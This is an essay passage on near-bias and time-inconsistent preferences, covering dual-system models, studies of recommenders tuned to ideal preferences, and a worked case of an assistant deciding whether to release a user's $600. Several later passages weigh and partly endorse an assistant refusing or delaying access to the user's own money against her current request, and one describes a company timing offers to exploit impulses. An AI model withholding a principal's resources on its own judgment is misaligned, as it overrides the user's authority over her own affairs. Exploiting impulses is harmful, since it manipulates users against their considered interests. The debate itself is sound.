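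An assistant can do harm even if its designers don't want to hold anyone's attention. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich models a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive system gets a reward of 1 from the donut and 0 from the kale, while the deliberate system gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the kale. The deliberate system makes the choice, but overriding the impulse reduces its reward by ψ.

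The deliberate system gains 2 units when the dieter chooses kale over the donut, so the dieter chooses kale today if ψ is below 2. When the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount it, the impulsive one more steeply. Peysakhovich's simulation uses discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, so the dieter orders kale for tomorrow if ψ is below 2 × 0.99/0.6, or 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore orders kale for tomorrow but eats a donut today.

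Peysakhovich then simulated dieters with a ψ of 5 walking around a grid. They made detours around the donut to reach the kale, but ate the donut if they started close to it. Ordinary inference, which assumes a single rational planner, concluded from these paths that the dieters liked donuts, even though it had the true discount factors. An assistant that relied on this conclusion would bring a dieter a donut rather than nothing, lowering the deliberate system's utility from 0 to −1. Peysakhovich inferred this harm from the mistaken rewards and didn't simulate the assistant. An adapted algorithm, which fits separate rewards for the two systems, correctly found that only the impulsive system had a positive reward for donuts. It could still be wrong if it made the wrong assumption about whether the impulsive system anticipates being overruled.

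The donut counts as a harm only "provided we assume system 2 utility is an individual's true utility", as Peysakhovich writes. People who think near-bias is an error shouldn't accept this assumption as it stands. System 2, the deliberate system, still discounts slightly. The two systems also differ in what they reward, so ignoring the impulsive one discards the pleasure of eating the donut as well as the pull of its nearness. Sidgwick would count that pleasure. If the two systems' units are comparable, the donut's total utility is 0, and bringing it does no harm.

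Those who count near-bias as part of what a person wants would reject the assumption, because the impulsive system belongs to the dieter too. Infante and colleagues would also ask for evidence, beyond a model that fits the paths, that anything in the dieter corresponds to the deliberate system's rewards.

On the third view, the assumption is true of some people and false of others. Most dieters would probably endorse choosing the kale. But someone recovering from an eating disorder may refuse a donut after careful deliberation and wish they could just eat it. Their considered judgement favours the impulse, so people don't always endorse the choices they make after thinking slowly.

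Even if the assumption is right, it doesn't justify nagging. With ψ at 5, persuading the dieter to drink kale while a donut is on the table gives the deliberate system 1 − 5 = −4, which is worse than the −1 from eating the donut. If the assistant removes the donut beforehand, the dieter drinks the kale without a struggle and gets 1.

### Feeds that follow what people say they want

A recommender can try to avoid these mistakes by learning what people say they want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one set of models to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. In an experiment with 6,488 people, they compared the resulting recommendations. Among the 2,504 people for whom the two approaches recommended different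 articles, the results were:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People were also willing to pay 19 per cent more for the service that followed their ideals. Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from willing readers.

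These results give some support to the view that a person's own judgement should decide. They are less clear for someone who, like Sidgwick, would add up pleasures regardless of their timing, because people enjoyed the articles chosen by the ideal-preference models less, and the experiment didn't follow them long enough to measure any later benefit. Those models tended to recommend personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, so readers may have felt better off partly because they had read something respectable.

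On a real social media feed, the gap between engagement and stated preference can be small. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the tweets the site's engagement-based algorithm picked for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, people preferred the algorithm's picks slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political picks 0.18 standard deviations less than the latest political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

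When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger fell. Partisanship also fell, but almost entirely because the new ranking left out tweets from the other political side. The ranking reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards the other side about the same. The result might differ with a larger pool of tweets, but it suggests that people's stated wishes can also be biased.

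How a system asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. Participants who set their preferences by a structured manual method were almost evenly split between their feed and the baseline. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that people often can't explain their preferences, because they know what they like without knowing how they came to like it.

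People's ideals may also include some temptation. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who engaged with less reliable news than they said they wanted. When participants designed a feed for an imaginary user, they made it more reliable but still tried to keep it engaging. The researchers selected participants because they showed this gap, so the study can't measure how common it is.

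### Unstable answers and a failed sleep reminder

A system that asks people what they want also has to decide what to do when they change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, people gave a different answer to the same case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Models trained on data from the people whose answers were least stable made more errors, and the models' errors grew over time.

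The kidney study involved no temptation, so it doesn't directly measure impatience, but it gives a rough idea of how often people's answers can change without temptation. An assistant that treated every departure from a plan as weakness would misread many of them. Keswani and colleagues say that when a preference changes, whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary.

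Interventions can also distort what the system delivering them learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent compared with a control group, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

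Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed that viewers wanted celebrity videos more than the algorithm had estimated. Viewers responded to the reminders, and the algorithm then showed them more celebrity content. The researchers call this a better match between content and users. It is better by the standard of revealed preference, but it doesn't show that the viewers wanted to be awake at three in the morning. A platform that wants to correct impatience has to keep its algorithm from treating responses to the correction as evidence that users want more of the same content.

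### Assistants that help people keep to a plan

*SwitchTube* (2026) describes "commitment interfaces", which let people set goals now and enforce those goals on them later. It is hard to choose how strict to make these tools. People easily tolerate weak limits, such as the time limits on Apple's phones, but also get round them easily. Earlier research generally found that stronger enforcement reduces screen time more. That makes a strict tool better at carrying out a person's plan, but it doesn't show that the plan should override what the person wants later.

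*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots helped people write good goals and specific plans, but people who used the more elaborate chatbots felt less committed and less inclined to act. It recommends leaving more of the thinking to the user. Lower commitment isn't always a failure, though, since some people may realize while working out the details that they never much wanted the goal.

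### A request to save and a request to spend

Suppose Maya asks an assistant in January to move part of her pay into savings and stop her from spending it. On a Friday in June, she asks it to release $600 for a weekend away. Like the person in the three-reward example, she has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95 a year. The weekend is worth 10 units to her, and the money would otherwise give her 18 units in ten years. On Friday, she values the savings at only 7.54 units. If the assistant had described the June weekend to her in January, she would have chosen the savings.

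Whatever its designers think of near-bias, the assistant should first find out whether anything has changed for Maya. For example, the weekend may be her sister's wedding. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a law article, explains that people who foresee temptation benefit from binding themselves, while people who discount because the future is uncertain do better with flexibility. The assistant should also show Maya what the $600 could grow to, in case she has underestimated it as Joel did.

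If nothing has changed and she understands the figures, the three positions give different answers:

| Position | What the assistant considers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Near-bias is an error | 18 for saving, 10 for the weekend | Advises her to wait, and holds the money if her January request allows it |
| Near-bias is part of what she wants | 7.54 for saving, 10 for the weekend | Sends the money |
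| Her considered judgement decides | Whether she wants the nearness of the weekend to count | Holds the money if she disowns its pull, and sends it if she doesn't |

An assistant that removed only present bias would value the savings at 10.78 and the weekend at 10, so it would also advise her to wait. If the savings were worth 16 instead of 18 before discounting, it would value them at 9.58 and favour the weekend, while an assistant that removed all discounting would still favour saving.

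The third approach depends on Maya's attitude to her own impatience, which Armstrong calls a meta-preference, as shown by what she says about it. Her January request, like signing a gym contract, is only weak evidence that she rejects her impatience. Saying on Friday that she knew she was giving in and wished she weren't would be stronger evidence. If she instead said that she had been too hard on herself in January and now wanted to enjoy her thirties, she would have revised her judgement, and the assistant should send the money.

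Knowing what Maya wants doesn't by itself give the assistant a right to withhold her money. Someone who is certain that 18 is better than 10 can still think the decision is Maya's. Her January request gives the assistant some permission, but it should at most advise a user who has never asked for restraint.

### Paternalism and exploitation

The assistant may be unsure whether Maya is giving in to an impulse she disowns. If she is and the assistant pays out, she loses 8 units. If she instead has an urgent need that it failed to detect, one that makes the money worth 40 now, refusing loses her 22. If these are the only two possibilities, the assistant should refuse only when the probability of temptation is above 22/30, or about 73 per cent. If the alternative to temptation is that she is content with her impatience, refusing loses her about 2.5 units by the weights she applies on Friday,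 and the threshold falls to about 24 per cent. This second figure is rough because it compares a loss measured with discounting to one measured without it. Neither figure includes any resentment she feels at being refused her own money.

The assistant could also hold the $600 for a few hours and then release it if Maya still wants it. Judging by the Nairobi experiment, a short delay would most discourage requests that depend on getting the money immediately, and it would do little harm when the need is real but not urgent. Maya should be able to skip the delay in an emergency.

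A company that profits when Maya spends could use the same knowledge against her. She would choose to save if it offered her the weekend a month in advance, so it could wait until payday and offer her a trip that leaves that evening, without telling her anything false. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that personal AI systems with long memories of their users could learn people's vulnerabilities and influence them in subtle, highly personalised ways. Users may also trust these systems as they would a friend.

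Someone who counts near-bias as part of what Maya wants can still object that the company chose when to sell to her, even though the sale matched her preferences at the time. Maya ranks her options one way a month ahead and another way on payday, and the company picked the ranking that made it money. The same objection applies to an assistant that always consults her when she is calm because its designers approve of saving.

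Both kinds of mistake are hard for the assistant to detect. If it always pays out, it may record each weekend as evidence that Maya loves weekends away, and suggest more of them. If it always refuses, it never learns which trips she would have been glad to take. Either policy could also change her preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help form people's preferences, so designers should govern that influence as well as try to satisfy existing preferences. Maya might come to value thrift because the assistant has made it a habit, and her later approval would then be weak evidence that refusing was right.

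The assistant could learn more by occasionally asking her about trips it paid for and trips it talked her out of. It should ask about the same trip more than once, since she may regret a trip the next morning and be glad she took it a year later.
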